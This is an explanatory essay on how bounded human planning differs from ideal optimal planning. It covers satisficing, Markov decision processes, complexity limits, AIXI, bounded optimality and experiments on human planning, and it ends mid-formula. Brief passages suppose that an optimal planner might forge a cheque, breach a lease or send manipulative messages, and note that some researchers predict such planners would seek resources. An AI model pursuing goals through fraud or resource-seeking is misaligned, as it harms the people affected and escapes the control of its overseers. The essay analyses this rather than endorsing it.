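# Bounded human planning and ideal optimal planning: how they differ and why it matters for predicting behaviour

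## Two ways of choosing means to an end

Planning is choosing among possible actions by working out what they would lead to. A planner has a goal, a state of affairs it wants to bring about, and arrives at a plan, a sequence of actions that should achieve it. The core of planning is means-end reasoning, which is reasoning from the goal (the end) to actions that would achieve it (the means).

Bounded planning is means-end reasoning with limited time, memory and attention, so the planner never considers most of the options. People plan this way. Optimal planning is choosing the best of all possible courses of action, given a goal, a picture of how the world works and every available resource. It is an ideal that economists and computer scientists can define exactly, but most problems have too many possibilities for anyone to achieve it.

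### Six hundred dollars by Friday

On Monday evening a tenant realises they are 600 dollars short for the rent due on Friday. Four familiar options come to mind: working extra shifts, getting an advance on next month's wages, borrowing from a sister, and selling a guitar. The pay for extra shifts would arrive a week too late, and the payroll office takes ten days to process an advance. The sister has lent money before and been repaid, so she will probably say yes. The tenant calls her, she agrees, and the tenant stops considering options without finding out what the guitar would sell for.

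An optimal planner in the same position would start from everything within the tenant's reach, including every possession and acquaintance, and compare every sequence of actions these permit. Some are ordinary options the tenant missed, such as returning a laptop that is still within its refund period, or selling the guitar and also working two days for a removal firm that pays cash. Others would never occur to the tenant, who therefore has no need to reject them. The planner could send each of 300 acquaintances a different message, worded to get a few dollars out of that person. It could let the flat to strangers for three nights in breach of the lease, or forge a cheque. The goal "600 dollars by Friday" excludes none of these options, so the planner would rule them out only if its way of valuing results counted the breach or the fraud as a loss.

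The two planners may still do the same thing. If borrowing from the sister is the best of all the options, the optimal planner rings her too, and a neighbour who overhears the call cannot tell which kind of planning led to it.

### The working parts of a planner

Both planners need a world model, a representation of what would happen if they took a given action. The tenant's world model includes the ten days at the payroll office. An optimal planner is optimal only relative to its model. If it wrongly believes that the guitar would sell for 900 dollars, it may plan to sell the guitar, and the plan will fail.

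A plan in the strict sense fixes every action in advance, while a policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation, so an agent that follows one can respond to new information. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of how programs learn from reward, illustrates the difference with an agent that makes two moves, each up or down. Going down first earns 20 whatever the second move is. Going up first leads to one of two places with equal probability. In one, a second "up" gives a reward of 30 and "down" gives nothing; in the other, the rewards are reversed. Every fixed plan that begins with "up" is worth 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15 on average, so the best fixed plan is to go down first. But an agent that can see where it has landed before making its second move can go up first and earn 30 every time. When the world is uncertain, optimal planning therefore means finding the best policy.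 The tenant's "ring her, and if she refuses, take the guitar to the shop on Wednesday" is also a small policy.

A policy need not come from planning. According to the robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), it can be a simple lookup table or involve an explicit search. Habits and reflexes are closer to the table. In *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) distinguish a habitual system, which relies on how actions turned out in similar situations before, from a planning system, which simulates consequences several steps ahead. People use a mixture of both. Suppose the tenant habitually rings the sister whenever money is short, without picturing her answer. Habit and planning lead to different behaviour when the facts change. If the sister lost her job last week, a tenant who plans will not ring her, whereas one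 who acts from habit will, and may stop only after several refusals.

On Monday evening the tenant considered only four means, checked them one at a time to see whether the money would arrive by Friday, and took the first that would do. This is a modest form of planning. Under Kuperwajs and colleagues' stricter definition, a planner also selects the action with the highest expected value, so the tenant might not qualify. The wider definition seems better, because simulating consequences separates planning from habit.

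The tenant's problem can be drawn as a search tree with Monday evening at its root. Branches lead from the root to each thing the tenant could do next, from each of those to whatever could follow, and so on until Friday. Search breadth is the number of alternatives a planner considers at a step, and search depth is the number of steps it looks ahead. With K alternatives at each of N steps, the tree has K<sup>N</sup> paths. Ten possible uses for each of the eight half-days from Tuesday to Friday give 10<sup>8</sup>, or 100 million, paths.

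A planner that cannot follow a branch to its end can stop partway and make a value estimate, a quick judgement of how good the situation it has reached is. The tenant judges "owing 600 dollars to a patient sister" acceptable without working through the months of repayment. The planner can then work backwards from these values, giving each earlier point the value of the best branch that leads on from it.

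The horizon is how many steps into the future count in the choice. Search depth is how much of that future the planner works out step by step. For a planner whose horizon ends on Friday, a loan at ruinous interest is an excellent means, because any repayment after Friday doesn't count. This can happen even with optimal planning, since the best plan for a four-day horizon may be a terrible plan for the year. Instead of a sharp cut-off, designers of learning programs often use a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of delay. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning*, with a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.99<sup>15</sup>, or 0.86. With a factor of zero, only the immediate reward counts.

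### Simon and "economic man"

The contrast between the two planners comes from an argument within economics. Economic theory had long assumed an "economic man", whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces to John Stuart Mill in 1844 and to whom later economists gave perfect foresight. Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations make decisions, thought this figure needed drastic revision. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) set out what economic man would have to do. He must attach a definite payoff to every possible outcome and rank all outcomes in a single order. He must also know which outcome each action would produce, or at least the probabilities. If A is the set of all available actions, V(s) the payoff of outcome s, and P<sub>a</sub>(s) the probability that action a leads to s, he picks the a in A for which the sum of V(s) × P<sub>a</sub>(s)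 over all outcomes is largest. Simon saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people do such computations when a choice is at all complex.

The doubt went back twenty years, to a field study in Milwaukee that Simon described in his Nobel lecture in economics, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978). Two public agencies ran the city's playgrounds together. Their heads seemed to agree on what the playgrounds were for, but constantly quarrelled over how to divide the money between upkeep and play supervision. The textbook remedy was to compare what an extra dollar would achieve on each side, but they could not, because nobody had a way to measure it. Each man instead pursued a nearer aim that matched his own work. The public works administrator wanted a green oasis, and the recreation administrator wanted a place for children to play with adult guidance.

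Simon's chooser looks for a good enough action rather than the best one. It sets a standard, which Simon called an aspiration level, examines alternatives one after another, and takes the first that meets the standard. Simon later named this satisficing, and in 1957 he introduced the term "bounded rationality" for the wider programme. He admitted that his evidence in 1955 was thin, since it consisted of common experience and some rough trials of his own. In one trial he used two middle-game positions in chess, where eight further moves by each side allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal continuations. By looking only for moves that led to a clearly won position, and checking the opponent's replies to those, he could examine fewer than 100. The trial shows how much work a chooser saves by accepting a good move, though two positions are little evidence of how people play.

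### Four scales of difference

The tenant and the optimal planner differ on several scales at once, and it pays to keep them apart.

One difference is which options the planner considers. Within the set A of available actions, Simon distinguished the smaller set that the chooser perceives. The optimal planner perceives every available action, whereas the tenant perceived only four. Laboratory studies of decision-making tend to hide this difference because experimenters give people a list of options. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013) observe in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* that in everyday life usually no one asks us to choose between A, B and C. They define options as representations of candidates for goal-directed action. By this definition, a means that the tenant never represents is not an option for the tenant, however cheap and effective it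 would have been. Kolodny (2013), in *Option generation in decision-making research*, accepted the definition but objected that it leaves open how people generate their options, which anyone forecasting the tenant's choice needs to know.

Planners also differ in how far ahead they follow each option. In *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing*, Mirrokni, Thain and Vetta (2018) treat this as a range, from looking a single move ahead to searching the whole remaining game. In their model of two competing firms, looking two moves ahead instead of one raised output by 12.5 per cent and the benefit to society by 5.5 per cent, but in another class of games it could make the joint result arbitrarily bad. These results concern groups of players, so they do not count against foresight for someone planning alone, as the tenant is.

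Planners also differ in how they value results. The tenant sorted outcomes into rent paid and rent not paid. Simon's example was a house seller who regards 15,000 dollars as acceptable, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. An optimal planner needs a finer scale that ranks every outcome against every other, so that it can compare getting 600 dollars and owing a favour with getting 600 dollars and giving up a guitar. People often lack such a scale. Someone comparing two jobs by salary, climate and prestige may have no common unit for them, so Simon proposed a separate aspiration level for each.

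The last scale is when the chooser stops thinking. The optimal planner stops when it has compared every option, and a satisficer stops when it finds an option that meets its standard. That standard can change. If the sister refuses and nothing else works out on Wednesday, the tenant may lower it and settle for 400 dollars now and a promise to the landlord, or may keep it and widen the search by asking friends for ideas. Simon expected both kinds of adjustment, and thought that more persistent choosers would rely more on widening the search.

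An economist can reply that, because thinking takes time and effort, stopping early is optimal once further search is likely to gain less than the effort is worth. Simon knew this argument and had worked out a version of it for the house seller. The best price to hold out for each day equals what the seller can expect to get by waiting. To calculate it, though, the seller needs the probabilities of all offers on all later days, which is more knowledge than it takes to accept or refuse the current offer. A real seller starts with a high price and adjusts it after seeing the offers, so the economist's argument may well describe what a good stopping rule would achieve, but it does not explain how the seller finds one.

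A system can be strong on one of these scales and weak on another. A person might list fifty ways to raise 600 dollars, far more than the tenant did, and still take the first one that looked adequate. AlphaZero, a program that plays expert chess and Go, uses a neural network with two outputs to guide its search. One identifies promising moves, which controls the breadth of the search. The other estimates who will win from a given position, which controls the depth by letting the program stop searching before the end of the game. But its options are limited to legal moves, which excludes other ways to win, such as distracting the opponent. Strength on one scale can also compensate for weakness on another. A planner with perfectly accurate value estimates needs to look only one step ahead, because the estimates already include anything a deeper search would find.

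The difference between the two kinds of planning affects how one would forecast behaviour. A predictor is a person, model or program that forecasts what an agent will do or write. It simulates the agent if it works by carrying out steps that correspond to the agent's own. How does each kind of planning work, and what resources does it need? Must a predictor of human beings simulate optimal planning, or only a search like the tenant's, which considers a few familiar means and stops early? And what would show that a trained AI system plans in the optimal way, given that both kinds of planner may make the same phone call?

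## Optimal planning over every available means, and what it costs

Computer scientists usually define optimal planning with a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a choice that unfolds in steps. It consists of:

- S, a set of states, each a complete description of the situation at one moment
- A, the set of available actions
- P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′
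- R(s), the reward for being in state s
- T, the horizon in steps

The probabilities P are the planner's world model. "Markov" means the present state is assumed to contain everything about the past that affects the future. If the tenant's sister grows less willing to lend after each loan, the state must include the number of past loans.

### Working backwards

An optimal policy has the highest expected total reward from every state. The mathematician Richard Bellman showed in 1957 how to find one by starting at the end. Let V<sub>t</sub>(s) be the expected total reward from state s when t steps remain and the planner makes the best choice at each of them. With no steps left, V<sub>0</sub>(s) is just R(s). For every larger t,

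V<sub>t</sub>(s) = R(s) + max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>s′</sub> P(s′ | s, a) × V<sub>t−1</sub>(s′)

This is the Bellman equation. The sum averages the values of all the states s′ that might come next, weighted by their probability. The "max" selects the action with the highest average. An action that brings no immediate reward can therefore be the best choice because it leads to valuable states, which is one reason some researchers predict that optimal planners would seek resources.

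*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) applies the equation to an office robot whose user wants coffee and has mail waiting. The robot can fetch either item and then try to deliver it. Delivering coffee succeeds 30 per cent of the time, and every other action always succeeds. If a coffee delivery fails, the robot still has the coffee and can try again. The robot earns 3 for each moment when no coffee request is outstanding and 1 for each moment when no mail is undelivered. The table gives the value of three situations in which the user is still waiting for both, with the best action in brackets.

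| Steps left | Robot holds nothing | Robot holds the mail | Robot holds the coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (any) | 1 (deliver mail) | 0.9 (deliver coffee) |
| 2 | 1 (fetch mail) | 2 (deliver mail) | 2.43 (deliver coffee) |
| 3 | 2.43 (fetch coffee) | not needed | not needed |

With one step left, delivering the mail is worth 1 and trying to deliver the coffee is worth 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. With two steps left, a robot holding the coffee has two chances to deliver it. If the first attempt succeeds, it earns 3 twice, and if it fails, it has one attempt left, worth 0.9. Holding the coffee is therefore worth 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 2.43. A robot holding the mail delivers it and earns 1 twice. So an empty-handed robot with three steps left fetches the coffee, because that is worth 2.43 and fetching the mail is worth 2. With only two steps left, it would fetch the mail. Someone who knew what the robot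 wanted, but not its horizon, could not predict which it would fetch.

### Ten options and twenty steps

The obvious alternative to working backwards is to list every sequence of actions and compare them all. Ten options at each of 20 steps give 10<sup>20</sup> sequences. A computer that checked a billion of them a second would take about 3,200 years. A computer a thousand times faster would take just over three years, but adding three steps to the plan would bring the time back to about 3,200 years.

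When there are few states, a planner can avoid checking every sequence of actions by working backwards, which computer scientists call dynamic programming. Many sequences pass through the same state, and the best way to continue from there does not depend on how the planner arrived. The planner can therefore solve each state once for each number of steps left and reuse the answer. According to Boutilier and colleagues, the work per step grows with the number of actions times the square of the number of states. With ten actions and 1,000 states, that is about 10 million operations a step, or 200 million for 20 steps, which a computer doing a billion operations a second would finish in a fifth of a second.

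The saving is even larger when actions have uncertain results, because the planner must then compare policies. Four yes-or-no facts describe the robot's situation, which makes 16 states. A three-step policy assigns one of four actions to each state at each step, so there are 4<sup>48</sup> policies, or about 8 × 10<sup>28</sup>. Dynamic programming finds the best one by evaluating 192 combinations of state, action and step.

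Each new yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states. If all that mattered about each of the tenant's 300 acquaintances was whether that person would lend money this week, there would still be 2<sup>300</sup> states, about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An analyst can make such a problem manageable by leaving out facts that seem irrelevant, and Boutilier and colleagues survey programs that do some of this automatically by grouping similar states. But a planner that must consider every available means can safely leave out very few facts, since almost any of them could make some unusual plan possible.

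Dynamic programming does not reduce the computation when the state has to include the whole past. Marcus Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) treats each complete history as a state, so each state occurs at most once in the agent's lifetime. The branches of the search tree therefore never rejoin, and the planner must compare all of them.

### How hard the general problem is

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, gives reasons to doubt that even a cleverer method could avoid the explosion in general.

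*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) studied a very simple kind of planning. A state is a list of facts, each true or false. Every action has preconditions, which must hold before the planner can take it, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. For example, selling a guitar requires owning one, and makes "has cash" true and "owns a guitar" false. Actions always work, the planner knows everything, and any plan that reaches the goal is acceptable.

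Even here, deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long the program takes. Computer scientists generally assume that the hardest of these, the PSPACE-complete problems, require exponential time in the worst case, though Bylander noted that nobody had proved it. His PSPACE-completeness result holds even if each action has just two preconditions and two postconditions. Much of the difficulty comes from actions that undo earlier progress. If actions could only make facts true, a plan would never need more steps than there are facts, but when they can also make facts false, the shortest plan may be exponentially long.

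Bylander found a few cases where finding a plan is easy. If actions have no preconditions, a planner can quickly find a plan by picking actions that achieve parts of the goal. He thought this was the only easy case that simple means-end analysis would solve. But even in this case, finding the shortest plan is NP-complete once actions can have two postconditions, which means that nobody knows a fast general method for it.

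Planning also gets harder when the planner cannot see the state. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, showed that the partially observed problem is PSPACE-complete, whereas the fully observed one takes only polynomial time. Partial observation makes the problem harder because the planner has to plan over its beliefs about the state. Suppose the office robot thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of mail. Its sensor detects mail 92 per cent of the time when there is some and gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when there is none. If the sensor reports mail, the probability rises to 0.92 / (0.92 + 0.05), or about 95 per cent. If it reports none, the probability falls to about 8 per cent. Different series of readings can lead to different beliefs, and the best action may depend on which belief the robot holds.

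If there is also no limit on the number of steps, the problem can become undecidable, which means that no program can solve every case, however long it runs. Boutilier and colleagues credit this result to Madani, Condon and Hanks, who considered whether some plan reaches a goal with more than a given probability. A program can try longer and longer plans and will eventually find one that is good enough, if one exists. If none exists, the program may search forever. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) extends the undecidability result to approximate answers when the aim is the best average reward over an unlimited future.

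Discounting makes approximation possible again. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after step 917 adds less than 0.01 to the total. The planner can ignore those later steps, but it still has to search a tree 917 steps deep.

These results all concern the worst case. Given the usual assumptions, no fast method is guaranteed to work on every planning problem, which makes a general-purpose planner that always finds the optimum implausible. A particular problem may still be easy, and the tenant's may well be.

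### AIXI, the limiting case

So far the planner has had a correct world model from the start. Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that begins without one and still plans optimally, in a certain sense. It considers every world that a computer program could generate. At each step it keeps the programs that would have produced everything it has observed so far, and chooses the first action of the policy p that maximises

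Σ<sub>q</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup> × V(p, q)

Here q is one of the remaining programs, ℓ(q) is its length in bits, and V(p, q) is the total reward that policy p would collect in the world that q generates. The factor 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup> gives simpler worlds more weight, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. AIXI learns by using each observation to rule out the programs that would have produced something else. Hutter describes the construction as replacing the known probabilities in the Bellman equations with this weighted mixture of worlds.

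Hutter argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also treats it as the upper bound on one formal measure of intelligence, the average reward an agent would earn across all computable worlds, with simpler worlds weighted more heavily. But AIXI is optimal only on average, under its own weighting. A world's weight depends on the length of the program that computes it, which varies with the programming language. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that with a badly chosen weighting, AIXI may never come to act optimally in its actual world.

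No computer can run AIXI, because AIXI would have to know which programs eventually halt, and no general method can determine that (*A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction*, 2020). Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that AIXI as usually defined cannot be computed even by a program that gives a provisional answer and keeps improving it until it is right, with no way to tell when that has happened. One obstacle is that two actions may be exactly equal in value, and no finite amount of checking may be enough to confirm the tie. The other is that, for an unlimited future, the original definition of value assumes that the agent survives forever. Such a program does exist if the agent accepts an action within some small margin of the best and the definition of value is changed slightly.

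Hutter also designed a version that a computer could run in principle, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps to choose an action. It first searches all proofs up to a certain length for programs that provably never overestimate their reward. At every decision, it runs all of these programs. Each outputs an action and an estimate of the reward, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. The time per decision grows as t × 2<sup>l</sup>. For l = 100, which is about the length of a 12-letter word in ordinary computer text, there are up to about 10<sup>30</sup> programs to run. At a billion programs a second, one decision could take about 40 trillion years, and Hutter expects the initial search for proofs to take much longer than that. *From AGI to ASI* concludes more generally that brute-force methods of this kind need very rapidly growing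 computing power for each equal gain in intelligence.

Hutter's mathematics also treats AIXI and its environment as two separate machines, neither of which can access the other's memory. Any real planner is a small part of the world it is trying to predict, which is the starting point of *The World Is Bigger!* (2025). Such a planner cannot hold a complete model of the world, because the world includes the planner itself and much more.

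### Planning a picnic and planning a life

Doubts about the ideal predate most of this mathematics. Leonard Savage was a statistician whose book *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) gave expected-utility theory one of its standard formulations. He recognised that the theory, like the proverb "look before you leap" taken to its extreme, would require a person to consider every possible policy for the rest of their life, in full detail, and choose one now. Savage thought this ridiculous because the task is far beyond human powers, and he added that people could not even plan a picnic or play chess that way.

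His remedy was to apply the theory only to "small worlds", simplified problems with few enough states and actions to compare. In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check it, or throw it away. With three actions and two states (the egg is good or rotten), there are only six outcomes, which anyone can compare.

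The difficulty is choosing the small world. Savage admitted he could give no precise rule for this and thought it might always depend on judgement and experience. The tenant's four ways to raise 600 dollars make up a small world, and someone who started from a different four could choose optimally among them and act differently.

In *Thinking about Acting* (2006), the philosopher John Pollock reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. The value of an action depends on what the person does next. Ringing the sister is worth little if the tenant never collects the money. So one has to evaluate plans rather than single actions. But plans of different scope can't be compared fairly. A plan to raise the rent and have dinner with a friend has a higher expected value than a plan to raise the rent, simply because it includes dinner. Removing this advantage would require comparing plans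 that cover everything the person will ever do. No real agent can construct such plans, let alone compare them, so nobody can follow the advice to choose the best plan.

Pollock's alternative is to make small plans and keep improving the whole. A person has a master plan, made up of all the local plans adopted so far, and should adopt a new local plan if adding it raises the expected value of the master plan. If the person later finds a better local plan, it can replace the old one. Unlike Simon's satisficer, this planner needs no standard of "good enough", because any improvement is worth adopting for the time being. But a planner who makes only small improvements can miss a better master plan that requires dropping many local plans at once. For example, someone who keeps finding better ways to manage life in an expensive flat may never consider moving to another town.

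A defender of the ideal can accept nearly all of these objections, because the Bellman equation defines which policy is best, and that definition can be correct even if nobody can compute the policy. The objections do count against using optimal planning as a description of how anyone decides or as a design for a machine.

### The best program for a given machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian distinguish four standards of rationality. Perfect rationality requires the agent to take the best action at every instant, given what it has observed. No agent meets this standard except in trivial environments, because choosing takes time. Calculative rationality requires only that the agent eventually produce the action that would have been best when it began to think. A chess program could meet this standard and still be useless, since it might take 10<sup>50</sup>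 times too long to choose a move and lose on time.

Metalevel rationality accounts for the resources that thinking uses. For each decision, the agent chooses the best combination of what to compute and what to do. But choosing what to compute is itself a computation, and often a harder one than the original problem. Russell and Subramanian therefore propose bounded optimality, which applies to the whole program instead of to single decisions. Let L<sub>M</sub> be the set of programs that machine M can run, and V(l, M, E) be how well program l does on that machine in environments E. A program l in L<sub>M</sub> is bounded-optimal if no other program in the set has a higher V. At least one such program exists for any machine with finite memory. For example, a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2<sup>67,108,864</sup> different programs, and at least one must play tournament chess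 as well as any other, but nobody knows which.

In an example from the paper, a machine has three decision rules. The first takes 2 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds for 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds for 0.7. The deadline comes at a random moment within 10 seconds, and the machine then uses the best answer it has. Running only the third rule produces an answer in time only if the deadline comes after 7 seconds, so its expected value is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the first rule and then the second has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no other program does better. On a machine twice as fast, running only the third rule is better, with an expected value of 0.455 compared with 0.375 for the first two in sequence. The best program therefore depends on the machine and the deadline as well as on the goal.

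Russell and Subramanian also simulated a mail sorter that had to read each address before the next letter arrived. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of neural networks did about 7 per cent better than the best single network, on the same hardware. The gain came from having a quick answer ready in case the next letter arrived early.

Bounded optimality judges a program only by how well it does, so the best program for a limited machine need not contain a world model, represent its goal or search at all. If a table of habits does better in the time available, the table is the better program. Some good programs, including AlphaZero, do resemble an optimal planner that searches the same tree but stops sooner. But adding more search can also make a program worse, as the third rule did on the slower machine.

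Russell and Subramanian suspected that calculatively rational designs are often a poor starting point for finding the best program, but they said this was unproven. Their examples are too simple to settle the question, because they describe each decision rule only by its running time and quality. How much the best program resembles an optimal planner probably depends on the problem. Search is unusually useful in chess, where the rules give a short list of moves, and probably less useful for the tenant, who has no such list.

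Finding the bounded-optimal program may be extremely hard, and Russell and Subramanian expected learning to play a large part in finding it. Evolution and experience have shaped human planning over a long time, so the tenant's habit of thinking of a few familiar means may be close to the best a human brain can do in an evening. Psychologists test this idea with what Kuperwajs and colleagues call resource-rational models, which assume that people make good use of limited mental operations.

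## How people plan: what they consider, how far they look and when they stop

People think slowly compared with the size of the problems they plan for. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, brain recordings suggest that people imagine future situations one at a time, taking about 800 milliseconds for each, or 75 a minute. The recordings also show a faster replay, with as little as 40 milliseconds between steps, whose role in planning is unclear. Even at that speed, a person could imagine only 1,500 situations in a minute, and the tenant's week had 100 million paths. People therefore have to leave out nearly everything, and they do much of this before comparing any options.

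### Starting from what is missing

In 1957 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on the General Problem Solver, a computer program that was also a theory of how people find means to an end. Its method, means-ends analysis, does this in fixed steps. The program compares the present situation with the goal, finds a difference, and looks up an action that tends to reduce that kind of difference. If some precondition of the action is missing, the program makes the precondition a subgoal and repeats the process for it.

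Newell and Simon illustrated means-ends analysis with a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference between the current situation and the goal is distance, which a car can reduce, but the car needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but nobody there knows that the parent wants one. The parent can tell them by telephone, so the first step in the plan is to call the shop.

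Means-ends analysis keeps the search narrow. A tenant who is 600 dollars short thinks of the familiar ways to get money, such as earning it, borrowing it or selling something. The tenant never considers sending three hundred separately worded messages to acquaintances, because they have no stored link between doing that and being short of money. The method is therefore only as good as its stored links, which programmers had to supply for the General Problem Solver.

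Looking for actions that reduce the difference between the current state and the goal also works badly when the way to the goal leads away from it for a while. In one puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two, and the cannibals may never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. About halfway through, the solver has to bring one of each back to the starting side. People often get stuck at this move, as one would expect if they use this strategy.

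Newell and Simon's main evidence came from students who solved logic problems while thinking aloud. Long stretches of the transcripts matched the program's steps. But what people say is only an indirect record of how they think, so later researchers looked for other ways to observe planning.

### Which parts of the problem people picture

People seem to simplify a problem before they plan, whereas the General Problem Solver works on a complete description of its problem. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who wants to pull a coffee table across the living room. A mental picture that includes the table but not the couch is easier to plan with, but the person may then back into the couch.

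Ho and colleagues express this trade-off as a formula. Let c be the set of obstacles that a person includes in the picture, π<sub>c</sub> the best plan for the simplified problem, and U(π<sub>c</sub>) how well that plan does in the real one. The value of the picture is

VOR(c) = U(π<sub>c</sub>) − |c|

where |c| is the number of obstacles included. In their mazes every step costs one point, and so does every obstacle in the picture. A block across the direct route is worth including, because a plan that ignores it runs into it. A block in a far corner costs a point and changes nothing, so the best picture leaves it out.

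In the first experiment, 161 people each moved a dot through 12 mazes that had seven obstacles each. They could see the whole maze from the start. Afterwards they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle, and they gave higher ratings to the obstacles that the formula would include.

To test whether people simply remember whatever was near their route, Ho and colleagues designed mazes in which some obstacles lay far from the best route but mattered for choosing it. After each maze, 78 people saw two locations and said which one had held an obstacle. The formula again helped to predict their answers. Another 88 people looked at the same patterns for the same length of time without planning a route, and 80 more followed markers along an earlier participant's route. The formula still helped to explain what the planners remembered after Ho and colleagues had allowed for what these two groups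 remembered. This is good evidence that planning itself directs attention to some parts of a problem and away from others.

Ho and colleagues' account doesn't explain how people know what to leave out. To find the best simplified picture of a maze, the researchers planned a route for every possible subset of obstacles. Seven obstacles require 128 plans, which is far more work than planning once with the complete maze. They say their procedure doesn't describe what happens in the mind.

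People can save planning effort by reusing old solutions. In *Cognitive maps are generative programs*, Kryven, Wyeth and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to find hidden exits in mazes built from repeated units, and analysed 20 of the mazes. The exit could be in any square still out of sight, so people had to plan under partial observation. The researchers chose layouts in which searching one unit at a time either took longer on average than the best search or gave no advantage. Most people still searched one unit completely, then moved to the nearest similar one and searched it in the same way.

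Kryven and colleagues suggest that people work out a good search for one unit and then repeat it, which gives a plan that is optimal within each unit but wasteful overall. Their model, which plans the same way, predicted people's choices better than an optimal planner or a planner with a short horizon. But participants earned nothing extra for short routes, so some may not have looked for them. In a pilot, people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking used this repeated search less often, but the main experiment did not replicate that result, so the link to saving mental effort is uncertain.

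### Which actions come to mind

Most everyday problems, unlike mazes, don't show the planner every possible move. In *Similar failures of consideration arise in human and machine planning*, Zhang, Langenkamp and colleagues (2025) propose that a quick value estimate largely decides which moves people think of. People first think of actions that worked well in similar situations, then work out what those actions would lead to this time. If the right action has a low estimate, they may never consider it, even though they would see its merits as soon as someone suggested it.

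They tested this with a game set in a train yard. Players earned points by pushing cargo onto targets and lost points when a train hit cargo. They could also flip switches to redirect trains. In the 60 training rounds, switching a train away from cargo was often a good move, but pushing cargo in front of a train never was. Players then faced two new kinds of problem, both of which required sacrificing a low-value piece of cargo to save a high-value one. In one, they had to switch the train towards the low-value piece, and in the other, they had to push that piece into the train's path. The table gives average scores as a percentage of the best possible score.

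| Experiment and condition | Switch the train | Push the cargo |
|---|---|---|
| 1: wait 7 seconds before moving | 94.5 | 62.5 |
| 2: wait 7 seconds before moving | 96.3 | 59.7 |
| 2: finish within 7 seconds | 84.3 | 36.9 |
| 3: finish within 7 seconds, after training | 66.0 | 17.4 |
| 3: finish within 7 seconds, no training | 53.1 | 15.6 |

Two results suggest that players failed to think of pushing, rather than considering it and rejecting it. Time pressure reduced their performance most on the push problems, as expected if they had time to consider fewer actions. Once players had solved one push problem, they became about 13 per cent more likely to solve the next ones, whereas solving one switch problem had no such effect.

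The third experiment fits the theory less well. If training had taught people to ignore pushing, people without training should have done better on the push problems, but they did slightly worse. Perhaps they already knew from ordinary life not to put things in front of trains, or perhaps pushing is harder to think of for some other reason. Zhang and colleagues have some evidence against the second explanation, because a program that searched the same problems without learned value estimates solved the push problems about as easily as the rest. When they added a neural network trained on the same kinds of rounds as the players, the program had the same difficulty with pushing as the players and matched their choices better. So experience probably affects which actions people consider, but the experiments don't show that the training rounds caused this blind spot.

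### Where people stop looking ahead

Once a planner has thought of an action, they can consider what might follow from it. *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) studied where people stop looking ahead. In the experiment, 46 volunteers moved between six boxes on a screen. At each box they chose between two keys, each leading to a different box, and every move gained or lost points. Each round required between two and eight moves, and eight moves allow 256 possible sequences.

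A few moves lost 140, 100 or 70 points, depending on the group, but opened the way to a gain of 140. In the 140-point loss group, people could always find an equally good sequence that avoided the loss. In the other groups, avoiding the loss often meant missing the best sequence.

Huys and colleagues' model assumes that after a large loss a person stops looking ahead with some probability g, and counts everything beyond that point as zero. The sequence "lose 70, then gain 140" then has a value of

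−70 + (1 − g) × 140

A person who always looks further (g = 0) values the path at 70. If g is above 0.5, the person gives the path a negative value and avoids it, even though it is profitable. In 40 of the 46 volunteers, the estimated chance of stopping was higher after a large loss than after other moves. Researchers call this pruning, because it cuts a branch off the search tree.

Pruning improved the model's fit even after Huys and colleagues had allowed for the volunteers' dislike of losses, which they weighed about 1.4 times as heavily as gains. This check was needed because someone who feels a loss of 100 as if it were 240 will also refuse to accept it for a gain of 140, even without pruning. The three groups also pruned about equally often, although pruning did not harm one group's results and greatly worsened the others'. Huys and colleagues conclude that pruning is closer to a reflex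 than to a strategy.

A planner who stops early still needs some idea of what lies beyond. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, found that people fill the gap from habit. In their account a planner looks k steps ahead and then adds a value remembered from past experience. With k = 3, the value of action a in situation s is

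Q(s, a) = r<sub>0</sub> + γr<sub>1</sub> + γ<sup>2</sup>r<sub>2</sub> + γ<sup>3</sup>Q<sub>habit</sub>(s′, a′)

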